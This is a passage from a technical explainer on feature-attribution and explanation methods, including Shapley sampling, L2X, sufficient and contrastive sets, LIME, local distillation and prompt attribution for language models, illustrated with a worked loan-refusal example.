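Suppose the first round on the loan draws the set {B}, which has a risk of 24. Adding A raises the risk by 30, removing B lowers it by 24, adding C changes nothing and adding D raises it by 8. If the second round draws {A, C}, the contributions of A, B, C and D are 30, 0, 24 and 8. The averages over both rounds are 30, 12, 12 and 8, which happen to be the exact Shapley values. The two rounds took 10 runs to measure eight contributions, while measuring each one separately would have taken 16.

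Using the same set for every factor also makes the ranking steadier. The variance of the difference between two factors' contributions is

Var(i − j) = Var(i) + Var(j) − 2·Cov(i, j)

If a set makes both factors look important, both estimates rise and their order is less likely to change. For card use and short history, shared sets cut this variance from 288 to 192. In the experiments, CMCS was about as accurate as the random-orders method at estimating all the scores, but it made clearly smaller errors in choosing the top factors.

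How often two factors swap places depends on the gap between their scores:

chance that j outranks i ≈ Φ( −√M · (φᵢ − φⱼ) / σᵢⱼ )

Here M is the number of rounds, σᵢⱼ is the standard deviation of the difference in one round, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. Suppose card use leads enquiries by 4 points and σᵢⱼ is 12. Enquiries then have about a 16% chance of taking card use's place after 9 rounds, and about 2% after 36. If the gap were half as large, it would take four times as many rounds to reach the same percentages. With an exact tie, each order has a 50% chance however many rounds are run, so the same file can produce a different list each time.

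A variant called CMCS@K concentrates its model runs on the factors near the cut-off. After 30 rounds on all the factors, it compares those on the provisional list with those off it, and does further runs on the pair whose plausible score ranges overlap most. It stops when no overlap exceeds a chosen tolerance, so a tie cannot keep it running forever. On ten tasks with a list of five, it needed 9% to 25% fewer model runs than SamplingSHAP@K, an earlier method with the same stopping rule. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, CMCS@K averaged 16,437 runs, compared with 21,939 for SamplingSHAP@K and 56,738 for plain CMCS, which keeps sampling every factor.

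These savings are less impressive when compared with exact calculation. Kolpaczki and colleagues used tasks with 10 to 20 inputs so they could calculate the correct answers. On a 14-input text task, CMCS@K averaged 568,261 runs, while exact calculation needs only 16,384, one for each possible set of inputs. CMCS@K needed fewer runs than exact calculation on four of the ten tasks. The German credit data, with over a million possible sets, is a better guide to how useful CMCS@K would be for models with more inputs. With a fixed number of runs and a list of three, the focused versions of CMCS mostly performed about as well as KernelSHAP.

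A fixed k also doesn't show how close the next factor came to making the list. A lender that stops at four reasons, as is common in the United States, will drop the fifth whether it scores 10 points below the fourth or 0.1. Including the next factor when its range overlaps with that of the last one listed would add one line to the list.

### Training a network to pick the factors

Sampling starts afresh with every case, whereas a learned selector does most of its computation once, in training. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early version called L2X, which trains two neural networks together. The selector takes in the whole case and picks k inputs. The predictor gets only those inputs, with zeros in place of the rest, and is trained to reproduce the model's output. Both networks are trained to make the predictions accurate, on the theory that inputs that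 allow accurate predictions must carry a lot of information about the output. Explaining a new case then takes one pass through the selector, compared with thousands of model runs for KernelSHAP.

L2X needs k to be set in advance and uses the same k for every case. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) attributes inconsistent results across settings to this preset number. No single k is right for the loan rule, because having no missed payment is enough for an approval, while a refusal takes two facts.

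A more serious flaw is that the selector can signal the answer through its choice of inputs. In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues trained L2X to pick a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor named the digit correctly 96% of the time. One pixel can't show which digit someone wrote, but the selector had the whole image, so it could classify the digit itself and pick a pixel position that stood for the answer. A loan selector could likewise list "recent enquiries" for every refusal and "short history" for every approval. The predictor would always be right, but the lists wouldn't show which inputs drove the decisions.

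Joint training can also leave out a factor that determines which other factors count. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. Heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death if troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be best if it is normal. A selector can list the imaging for some patients and the X-ray for others without ever listing troponin, because the predictor can infer the troponin result from which test is listed.

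Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor first, on cases with randomly hidden inputs, so the two networks cannot develop a code. They use a predictor trained the same way, EVAL-X, to check other selectors. A newer method trains both networks together but fills the hidden inputs with random values from the data instead of zeros, which makes it much harder for the predictor to tell what is missing. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) tested this method on simulated data where one input determines which others matter.

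| Selector | Cases where it listed the deciding input | Time to train and explain 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | about 58% | 3 seconds |
| INVASE | about 51% | 79 minutes |
| REAL-X | 100% | 76 seconds |
| Hide&Seek | 100% (median) | 5 seconds |

Results were worse on real records from 30,000 credit-card clients, in which bills and payments from consecutive months were highly correlated. Ellinson and colleagues generated the outcomes from known formulas so they could check which listed factors were correct. On the three formulas with a deciding input, Hide&Seek found 87% to 96% of the true factors, but 28% to 39% of the factors it listed were wrong. At that rate, a reviewer would waste about a third of her checks.

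A short list can pass the EVAL-X check and still be a code for the prediction. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes ten-word lists picked from film reviews to signal the predicted label. They scored 83.7% on the check, high enough to escape detection.

### Sets that settle the decision

Another approach is to find sufficient sets instead of ranking the factors, such as {A, B} and {A, C} for the loan refusal. Methods for finding these sets make different assumptions about the other factors, so their guarantees vary in strength.

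*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed sufficient input subsets, which must produce the same decision when all the other inputs are missing. The method starts with the full case and removes inputs as long as the decision holds. In the loan example, it can remove card use without changing the risk, and then the enquiries, which lowers the risk to 54. Removing either of the remaining facts would reverse the refusal, so the method stops at {A, C}.

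The method can then look for more sets among the leftover inputs. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) gives the conditions for a full collection: each set is enough for the decision on its own, no set contains an unnecessary input, no two sets overlap, and the inputs left over are not enough for the decision. The loan's collection has only one set, because the other valid set also includes the missed payment.

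Anchors, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, looks for a rule that holds with a stated probability, such as 95%:

P( f(z) = f(x) | z fits the rule ) ≥ 0.95

where x is the case and z is a randomly varied version of it. If half of the varied applicants have high card use and half, independently, have a short history, the rule "missed payment" leads to a refusal 75% of the time. That is too low, so the rule needs a second fact. If both shares are 80%, the figure rises to 96% and "missed payment" is enough. The list gets shorter although the lending rule is the same.

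An abductive explanation removes the probability. It is a smallest set S (nothing in it can be dropped) that guarantees the decision for every possible case y:

if y has the same values as x on S, then f(y) = f(x)

*Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity in Tech Workplaces* (Sonna, Momo and Grastien, 2026) shows how to find a set of answers that is enough to guarantee a model's prediction. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict from 19 yes/no answers whether a technology worker will seek treatment, and converted it into a logical formula. Taking one worker's answers, they let them vary one by one. Each time, software checked whether any combination of the answers allowed to vary would change the prediction. If so, the latest answer was fixed again and kept in the explanation. Otherwise, it was left out. One worker's explanation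 contained eight of the 19 answers, including family history and awareness of company benefits.

The order of these checks can determine the list. If the software frees the loan facts in the order A, B, C, D, it ends with {A, C}, and if it tries C before B, it ends with {A, B}. Both lists are correct, but rearranging the columns would change the explanation an applicant gets.

The guarantee can also make lists long. Eight factors are a lot for a reviewer to check, and some may only rule out combinations that no real worker would have. Anchors can give shorter lists because it allows some exceptions.

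A form with fixed fields always has a sufficient set, since the whole record is sufficient. Text may have none if the guarantee has to cover every longer text that contains the chosen passage. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) give the example of "great" in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*. The word is positive alone but also appears in "not great". They found cases like this in nine of ten datasets of molecules, proteins and text. In a set of film-review phrases, 21% of entries appeared inside another with the opposite label, although that figure is high partly because the dataset includes fragments of its own sentences. Testing only deletions from the original text avoids the problem, but the guarantee then doesn't cover any other text.

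### Changes that overturn the decision

A sufficient set explains why the refusal stands, but a person contesting the refusal needs to know what would overturn it. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of factors that can change the prediction if their values are allowed to vary. For the loan, these sets are {A} and {B, C}. Disproving the missed payment would overturn the refusal, as would disproving both high card use and short history.

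Each kind of set can be worked out from the other. A sufficient set must include at least one factor from every overturning set. If it missed one, changing the factors in that overturning set could reverse the decision while the sufficient set stayed the same, so it would not guarantee the decision. If the overturning sets are {A} and {B, C}, the smallest sets that include a factor from each are the sufficient sets {A, B} and {A, C}. In the other direction, the smallest sets that include a factor from each of {A, B} and {A, C} are the overturning sets {A} and {B, C}.

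Mathematicians call such selections minimal hitting sets. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) presents the general result, which implies that a factor appears in some sufficient set exactly when it appears in some overturning set. An irrelevant factor, such as recent enquiries, appears in neither kind of set. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) begins to extend this link to sets that hold only with a stated probability.

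This duality can save computing time, because collecting overturning sets and finding their smallest hitting set is often quicker than searching directly for the smallest sufficient set. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every problem, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice. For a single decision tree, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that software can find all the overturning sets in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the tree and the number of inputs. The same does not hold for finding all the sufficient sets.

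The duality also gives a quick check for discrimination. Sonna and colleagues call a decision biased if every abductive explanation for it includes a protected attribute. Gender was in every explanation for 393 of 1,257 predictions. A factor is in every abductive explanation exactly when changing it alone can overturn the decision, so testing a yes/no attribute takes one extra run of the model and no solver. An employer could test every rejection this way, whether or not the attribute scored high enough to make the list. That would catch cases like Huang and Grote's rejected job applicant, whose race changed the result but counted for less than his experience.

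### Several lists, all valid

When there are several sufficient sets, showing only one can mislead. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2024) describes a lender that approves anyone who is over 20 and borrowing for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. A 30-year-old student with a score of 750 and a balance of 60,000 qualifies in all three ways. If the explanation names only age and purpose, she can't tell that her credit score alone would have been enough. Showing every set would solve the problem here, but a larger model may have far too many to show.

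Three proposed indices combine the sets into one score per factor. The Holler-Packel index counts the sets that contain the factor. The Deegan-Packel index splits one point equally among the factors in each set, then adds up each factor's shares. The responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set that contains the factor.

| Decision and factor | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility |
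|---|---|---|---|
| Approval: age | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Approval: purpose | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Approval: credit score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Approval: bank balance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal: missed payment | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Refusal: high card use | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Refusal: short history | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Refusal: recent enquiries | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Simple counting gives the approval's four factors the same score, even though two of them are each enough for approval on their own. Responsibility gives the missed payment the same score as the two facts that substitute for each other. Only the Deegan-Packel index gives different scores in both cases.

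Biradar and colleagues tested the indices on models like those of Slack and colleagues, which hide their discrimination from SHAP and LIME. One such model used race to classify 6,172 criminal defendants. SHAP ranked race first in 41.6% of test cases, Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel each did so in 86.7%, and responsibility did so in 94.6%. Responsibility's lead is less useful than it looks, because it also ranked each of two irrelevant inputs first, often tied, in about 60% of cases.

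Computing the indices requires every abductive explanation for a case, and for most common types of model even finding one is hard. The indices also lose information by giving each factor a single number. From the refusal's scores of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, a reviewer can't tell that card use and short history are alternatives. When there are only a few sets, a sentence works better, such as "missed payment, together with either high card use or a short credit history". This names three factors, and from it a reviewer can predict the refusal and see that correcting the card-use entry alone won't help.

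### Grouping columns before the cut

Merging related columns can remove the ambiguity. If the lender treats card use and short history as one factor, "weak credit record", the Shapley values become 30, 24 and 8. The tie disappears, and the only minimal sufficient set is the missed payment plus the weak credit record.

Merging also keeps a factor from being left off the list because its score is split among several inputs, as might have happened with the age bands in the Colorado tool. Suppose a lender records six monthly card balances, and each adds 4 points to an applicant's risk. Together they add 24 points, but a list that leaves out inputs scoring below 5 points would omit all six.

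Adding up the Shapley values of a group of factors can give a different result from scoring the group as a single factor. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three facts all hold and 0 otherwise. Scored separately, each fact gets 1/3, so two of them add up to 2/3. If those two are scored as one factor, they get 1/2, because the credit is now split equally between the group and the third fact. Under the responsibility index, a merged factor can never score more than its members' scores combined. Neither Shapley result is wrong, but an office should use the same procedure for every case, or its rankings will not be comparable.

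Correlation alone is a poor reason to merge inputs. Income and postcode may be correlated, but a combined factor called "financial and local circumstances" would give a reviewer nothing definite to check and could hide the model's use of postcode as a stand-in for race. The six card balances make a better group because they record the same kind of fact and a reviewer can check them on one statement. The reviewer still needs to see each balance, since an error may affect only one month.

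## Fitting a small readable model to the decision

An analyst can also get a top-factor list by training a simple model, known as a surrogate, to imitate the large one and then reading the factors off the surrogate. A global surrogate imitates the large model on every case, and a local surrogate only on cases close to the one under review.

The loan rule has a compact global surrogate, a tree that checks missed payments, then card use, then credit history. It matches the lender's decision for all 16 possible applicants without using recent enquiries. Large models can rarely be reduced to three checks. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, considered finding readable explanations that hold for the whole of a complex model an open challenge, and proposed a local method instead.

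### LIME step by step

Their method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it needs only the model's outputs and no access to its internals. It makes a list in five steps:

1. Describe the case in units a person can recognise, such as words, patches of an image or the four loan facts. Each unit is 1 when present and 0 when switched off.
2. Make altered copies of the case by switching off random units.
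3. Run the large model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum with at most K terms to the recorded outputs.

The weight in step 4 is

π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

where D is the distance between the case x and the copy z, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Step 5 then finds the coefficients w that minimise

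Σ π(z) · [ f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d) ]²

with no more than K of w₁ to w_d different from zero. To choose the K units, LIME uses the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. It then refits the chosen units without the penalty. With 5,000 copies, explaining a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. An image network took about ten minutes.

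Ribeiro and colleagues tested the lists on models whose true factors they knew. They trained small classifiers on book and DVD reviews so that no decision used more than ten words, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words. That figure doesn't show how many wrong words were also on the lists, and the classifiers were much simpler than the models that most need explaining.

The lists also exposed bad models. One classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but its list for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. Ribeiro and colleagues built a deliberately bad classifier that used the snow in the background to distinguish wolves from huskies. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted it before they saw LIME's explanations and 3 did afterwards. The students all saw the same pictures twice, with no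 comparison group, so the second look may explain some of the change.

### How near is near?

The refused loan applicant shows what the width does. Her four facts have only 16 combinations, so LIME can run them all instead of sampling. If the squared distance is the number of facts switched off, the coefficients are:

| Width σ | Weight of a copy with one fact off | Missed payment | High card use | Short history | Recent enquiries |
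|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 30 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 30 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 8 |
| No limit | 1 | 30 | 12 | 12 | 8 |

In a narrow neighbourhood, the copies with one fact switched off get far more weight than the rest, so the coefficients approach the scores from removing one input at a time. With no limit on the width, the coefficients equal the Shapley values. Enquiries rank second at widths below about 1.2 and last above that. An analyst who wants the top two factors can therefore get either "missed payment, recent enquiries" or "missed payment, high card use" by changing the width, which has nothing to do with the lender or the applicant.

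The same thing happens with real data. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, explained one decision of a wine classifier. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. Raising the width from 0.75, LIME's default for tabular data, to 100 changed the order of the factors. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that even when the large model is a plain weighted sum, one setting can make some important factors disappear from LIME's explanation.

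*Green LIME* (2025) recommends a small width when the model's behaviour changes sharply from case to case, but adds that an analyst who doesn't know how the model behaves may have no reasonable way to choose one. Researchers still disagree about how to set the width.

A wide neighbourhood can also bring in factors from a rule that doesn't apply to the case. Suppose a bank judges existing customers by salary and savings, and new ones by employer and deposit. Some altered copies of an existing customer's file will switch her to "new customer", and the bank's model will then use her employer. LIME may list the employer although it played no part in her decision. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) proves that Shapley values have this fault too, and reports that LIME has similar trouble. Inputs that the model never uses for anyone are less of a worry, because *Looking Deeper into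 Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that LIME gives them coefficients of zero, apart from sampling noise.

### What random copies do to the list

With more than a few factors, LIME has to sample, so two runs on the same case can give different coefficients. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this variation on a model that predicts from 12 inputs whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each run used 5,000 copies. The median correlation between the rankings from two runs on the same person was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP. LIME's top three factors were identical in at least half of the comparisons. This is reassuring for short lists from small tables, but the test doesn't cover models with hundreds of inputs and many near-ties.

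The formula's fit was a bigger problem. LIME's formula typically accounted for only about 55% of the weighted variation in the model's outputs near the case (a median R² of 0.545), and in a fifth of the explanations it accounted for less than half. Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested showing users an estimate of how well the formula fits. A reviewer who gets only the factor names can't tell how closely the formula imitates the model.

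Repeating the process reduces the noise. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) ran LIME 20 times on each example for this reason. Other remedies change how the copies are made, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys variants that replace purely random changes with samples drawn from neighbouring cases. Repetition doesn't correct a badly chosen width, because all 20 runs use the same one.

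### Local distillation

Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, fit a small linear model to real past cases instead of artificial copies. An opaque model, the teacher, guides the fit in two ways. It chooses the neighbours, since a past case counts for more if the teacher's prediction for it is close to its prediction for the new case. It also adds one data point, its own prediction for the new case, which pulls the small model towards the same answer. The small model's coefficients β minimise

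½ Σ Sⱼ(yⱼ − xⱼ·β)² + (μ / 2√n)(t − x·β)² + λ Σ|βᵢ|

Here yⱼ is the real outcome of past case j, Sⱼ is its weight, x is the new case and t is the teacher's prediction for it. The effective number of neighbours is n, and μ is the error of a single linear model for all cases divided by the teacher's error. The teacher's prediction therefore has more influence on the fit when the teacher is much more accurate than the single linear model or when there are few neighbours. The last term is the lasso penalty. If the teacher is no better than the single linear model, the method uses that model instead.

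Craig and colleagues tested this on 17 public datasets of 159 to 4,177 cases each, on subjects such as house prices, wine quality and the strength of concrete. The teacher was TabPFN, a neural network already trained to make predictions from tables. The local models beat a single lasso on all 17 datasets and kept a median of 94% of the teacher's advantage over the lasso, ranging from 72% to 104%.

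The paper reports list lengths for only two worked examples, and neither list is very short. For one car's fuel economy, the local model used seven of the eight features. For the activity of a breast-cancer gene, it used a median of 94 of 17,322 other genes, compared with 123 in the single lasso. Craig and colleagues then refitted each model 100 times with a little random noise and kept the genes that appeared in more than 90 of the refits, which left a median of 15. In simulations with known factors, the same filter reduced wrong selections per case from roughly 8–12 to fewer than 2.5 and kept 86% to 95% of the right ones.

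Choosing neighbours by predicted outcome can group cases that have little in common. In the loan example, an applicant with only a missed payment has a risk of 30, and one with a short history and many enquiries has a risk of 32. They share none of these facts, but the method would treat them as close neighbours and fit a formula that blends the two. The simulations show this effect for one factor, whose influence depended on two others in a way that hardly showed in the predicted outcome. The correlation between its estimated and true influence was only 0.14 to 0.34.

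### Same answers, different reasons

In local distillation, the small model makes the final prediction, so its coefficients are the real reasons for that prediction, but they may not be the teacher's reasons. An office that uses the teacher to make decisions but shows reviewers the small model's factors could mislead them, even if the two models always made the same predictions.

In the late-fee example, a surrogate that used late fees instead of missed payments would match every past decision, even though the lender's rule ignores late fees. A reviewer who found that an applicant's late fee was a clerical error might then expect an approval. Correcting the error would change the surrogate's prediction but not the lender's decision. Comparing the two on past cases could not have revealed this difference, because no past applicant had a late fee without a missed payment, or the reverse.

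Atienza, Bresson and colleagues, in *Cutting the Black Box*, treat the two kinds of agreement as separate goals. Their small model classifies images from named concepts. One part of its training rewards matching the large network's outputs, and another rewards matching its reasons, by requiring that the activity in one of the large network's inner layers can be reconstructed from the small model's intermediate results, and vice versa. This is stricter than requiring equal outputs, but it doesn't prove that the reasons match, because two models can hold the same information and use different parts of it to decide.

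### Letting the named factors decide

Some designs avoid the problem by making the decision from the named factors. In a concept bottleneck model, one part turns the input into concepts such as "long legs", and a second part predicts the answer from the concepts alone. A factor that isn't among the concepts can affect the answer only through them.

The second part can still be hard to read. *Enhancing CBMs Through Binary Distillation with Applications to Test-Time Intervention* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with a sum of small decision trees over yes/no concepts. Accuracy fell from 79.8% to 75.9% on bird photographs and from 89.6% to 88.8% on news topics.

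The trees also pick out a few concepts for a person to check. In a test on bird images whose backgrounds changed between training and testing, correcting seven groups of up to three concepts made the tree version as accurate as a linear version after 30 corrections. This gain depends on the reviewer getting the concepts right.

A concept's name doesn't guarantee that the model measures that concept. The original bottleneck scored 79.8% on ordinary bird photographs but 51.8% on photographs with changed backgrounds, which suggests that its concept detectors relied partly on the scenery. Shen and colleagues show a bird wrongly marked as having long legs, perhaps because long-legged birds often appear near water. Listing "long legs" as a top factor would correctly describe how the model used its concepts to reach a decision, but would hide the mistake it made in detecting them.

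He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, apply a similar idea to language models. For a task such as approving loans, the language model proposes yes/no factors, for example stable employment or an acceptable debt ratio. The researchers then describe up to 256 combinations of factors and ask how likely approval is, on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". From the answers they fit

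log-odds of approval = α + Σ βⱼfⱼ + Σ γᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ

where fⱼ is 1 if factor j is favourable, βⱼ is its own effect, and γᵢⱼ is the extra effect of two factors together. Nobody knows in advance what probability the model means by "likely", so the fitting alternates between estimating a number for each phrase and improving the formula. For a new applicant, the language model reads the file and fills in the factors, and the formula decides. If the file leaves some factors open, the language model proposes 50 plausible ways to fill them in, and the system averages the results.

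With the language model Qwen-3-32B, IDEA averaged 78.6% accuracy on five datasets. Asking the same model directly for a probability gave 73.2%, and GPT-5.2 with written reasoning scored 77.9%. IDEA was right about only 68.9% of applicants in a German credit dataset where 70% are good risks, so approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate.

He and colleagues also asked three credit analysts to name the factors for this dataset without seeing the language model's. The analysts named nine and the language model seven, with six in common. The paper reports an 85.7% overlap, which is the share of the model's factors that the analysts also named. The model named only two thirds of the analysts' factors, missing the applicant's existing relationship with the bank, regional economic conditions and the quality of the guarantor. Adding these three improved accuracy by 2.3%. In one case,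 the formula gave a customer of 15 years only a 67% chance of approval because it had no factor for loyalty.

Removing factors had a larger effect. When the researchers retrained the formula leaving out one factor at a time, credit accuracy fell by 3.2 points on average and by 8.4 points without employment stability. When they removed the strongest factors first, accuracy fell to 64.8% with 30% of the factors removed and to 54.1% with half removed. These tests show that the factors help predict who repays, but not that the language model would rely on the same factors if it made the decision directly.

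The formula is easy to edit. An expert who thinks a factor shouldn't count can remove it from the formula completely by setting its coefficients to zero. Telling the language models to ignore a factor removed only 6% to 43% of its influence. The factor may still influence the edited system's decisions, because the language model reads the whole file when it fills in the other factors. For example, a bad credit history could affect how it rates someone's job.

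In a user study, experts' edits corrected 38 of 100 decisions that IDEA had got wrong, while giving a language model the same feedback in words corrected 12. The sample included no correct decisions, so the study couldn't measure how many of those the edits would spoil.

### Readable from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against surrogates in 2019. She argued that a surrogate could replace the opaque model if it matched it perfectly. Otherwise, the surrogate will be wrong about some cases, and the person relying on it won't know which. She also argued that on tables with meaningful columns, readable models can often be about as accurate as opaque ones. She concluded that high-stakes decisions should use a readable model from the start.

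Readable models can be nearly as accurate as opaque ones, despite the usual objection that they lose accuracy. Craig and colleagues, who share Rudin's view that a model should be transparent by construction, found that a single linear model for fuel economy had about twice the squared error of TabPFN, but their local models, which are also readable, nearly closed the gap. An opaque model helped even less once He and colleagues had good factors. Replacing IDEA's formula with a small neural network added 0.7 points of accuracy on average, which was not statistically significant.

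Rudin's argument is harder to apply to text and images, because a photograph has no meaningful columns and a reviewer would learn nothing from a formula over its pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a method that worked for any model partly because many of the most accurate models were not readable. Concept bottlenecks and IDEA offer a compromise: they process the input opaquely but end with a readable step. Shen and colleagues compare one bottleneck with another, not with an unrestricted network, so their figures don't show how much accuracy, if any, this compromise loses.

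For records that already have named fields, such as loan applications, a lender should try a readable model first and use a surrogate only if the gain in accuracy justifies it. Even with a readable model, reviewers may need a short list, as the Colorado screeners did with a regression on 461 inputs.

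## Tracing which parts of a prompt or tool result moved a language model

A language model may receive a loan case as a bank statement, two letters and a call transcript instead of a form. These can run to thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), so the natural factors are sentences, passages or whole documents. These factors often depend on each other, as when one page states a rule and another contains the fact that triggers it. The model also answers in text, so there is no risk score to divide among the factors.

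### Turning an answer into a number

The usual solution is to keep the answer the model gave and measure how likely it would be to give the same answer to a changed prompt. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the answer, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

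log p(R | C, Q) = Σ log p(rᵢ | C, Q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

Here R is the answer, made up of tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, C is the case file and Q is the question.

Suppose the answer "Refuse the loan" has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. Their product is 0.684, and its natural logarithm is −0.38. Without the sentence about a missed payment, the first probability drops to 0.2 and the others stay the same. The product is then 0.152 and its logarithm is −1.88. The sentence's score is the difference between the two logarithms, 1.50.

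This number depends on the exact wording of the model's answer. If deleting a sentence led the model to write "Decline" instead of "Refuse", the sentence would appear to matter even though the decision was the same. For yes/no decisions, it is safer to compare the model's scores for "yes" and "no" at the point where it answers, as *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) does.

An analyst can also score one statement in a long answer, given everything the model wrote before it, but this can hide a source's influence. If the answer has already mentioned the missed payment, deleting the payment record may hardly affect the recommendation that follows, because the model can still read about the payment in what it already wrote.

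### Deleting sentences at random

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simple way to score the sentences in a prompt:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Make copies in which each sentence has a 50% chance of being left out.
3. For each copy, calculate the probability of the original answer and convert it to log-odds.
4. Fit a weighted sum to the results with the lasso, and use each sentence's coefficient as its score.

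This is close to LIME with every copy weighted equally. The lasso needs few copies because most answers depend on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs of the model were enough for an article of 98 sentences, and two sentences accounted for most of the effect. Deleting one sentence at a time would have taken 99 runs. That method would also miss any fact that appears twice, as it missed high card use in the loan example, while random deletion sometimes removes both mentions.

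Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on question answering and news summaries with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. They also checked how well the scores predicted the effect of deleting random groups of sentences. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat four alternatives: deleting one sentence at a time, gradients, similarity between sentence and answer, and attention weights, which show how much the model draws on each earlier token. Attention did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite improved further with up to 256 runs.

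ContextCite looks for the sentences that caused an answer, whereas ordinary citations point to sentences that support it. Suppose a model misreads "no missed payments since 2019" as a missed payment in 2019. A search for supporting evidence may find nothing, but ContextCite should point to the misread sentence, which the reviewer needs to see. ContextCite can also expose a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in a document to take control of the model. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, the injected text ranked first more than 95% of the time.

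Other methods need less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up deleting pieces of text one at a time by using a smaller model as a stand-in and by scoring large blocks of text before individual sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) replaces repeated deletion with a predictor trained to combine the model's attention weights.

### Words that only work together

ContextCite gives each factor a single number, which is not enough when the effect of one word depends on another. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model rates how positive it is with one or both of two words hidden:

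| Words left visible | Rating |
|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 2 |
| "never" only | −2 |
| "fails" only | −2 |
| neither | 0 |

The best-fitting weighted sum gives each word a score of +1, and so do Shapley values. A list based on these scores would show two positive words, although each makes the sentence negative without the other. The weighted sum accounts for only 18% of the variation in the ratings. With one extra term for the pair, the fit is exact:

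rating = −2·(never) − 2·(fails) + 6·(never and fails)

Finding the right pairs and larger groups is difficult because a text of 100 words has about 79 million possible groups of up to five. SPEX assumes that only a few groups matter and chooses which words to hide using an error-correcting code, the kind that lets a receiver repair a garbled message. Each batch of runs measures the effects of many groups added together. Since most effects are close to zero, a total often contains only one large effect. In that case, changing which words are hidden makes the effect switch between positive and negative, and the pattern of switches identifies the words in the group.

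SPEX can handle inputs with about 1,000 parts, such as words or sentences. When random words were hidden from large inputs, it predicted the model's output up to 20% more accurately than methods that give each word one score. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They gave the model a version of the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. It answered a true-or-false question about pulling the lever incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the word "trolley". The SPEX results showed that both uses of "trolley" combined with "pulling" and "lever" to push the model towards the wrong answer, which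 suggests that it was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many for the same accuracy. In the interactions SPEX found, when a group of words matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. Decision trees are good at learning this kind of structure, so ProxySPEX runs the model with random inputs hidden, fits a series of small trees to the results and reads the interactions from the trees.

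Butler and colleagues tested budgets equivalent to about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 inputs. ProxySPEX predicted the outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than the lasso with the same number of runs. It needed about 200 interaction terms, far too many to show a reviewer, but software can search them for the few inputs whose joint removal should change the output most. The inputs chosen this way affected the output over 20% more than the lasso's choices. This addresses the problem that the inputs with the highest individual scores may not make the best short list.

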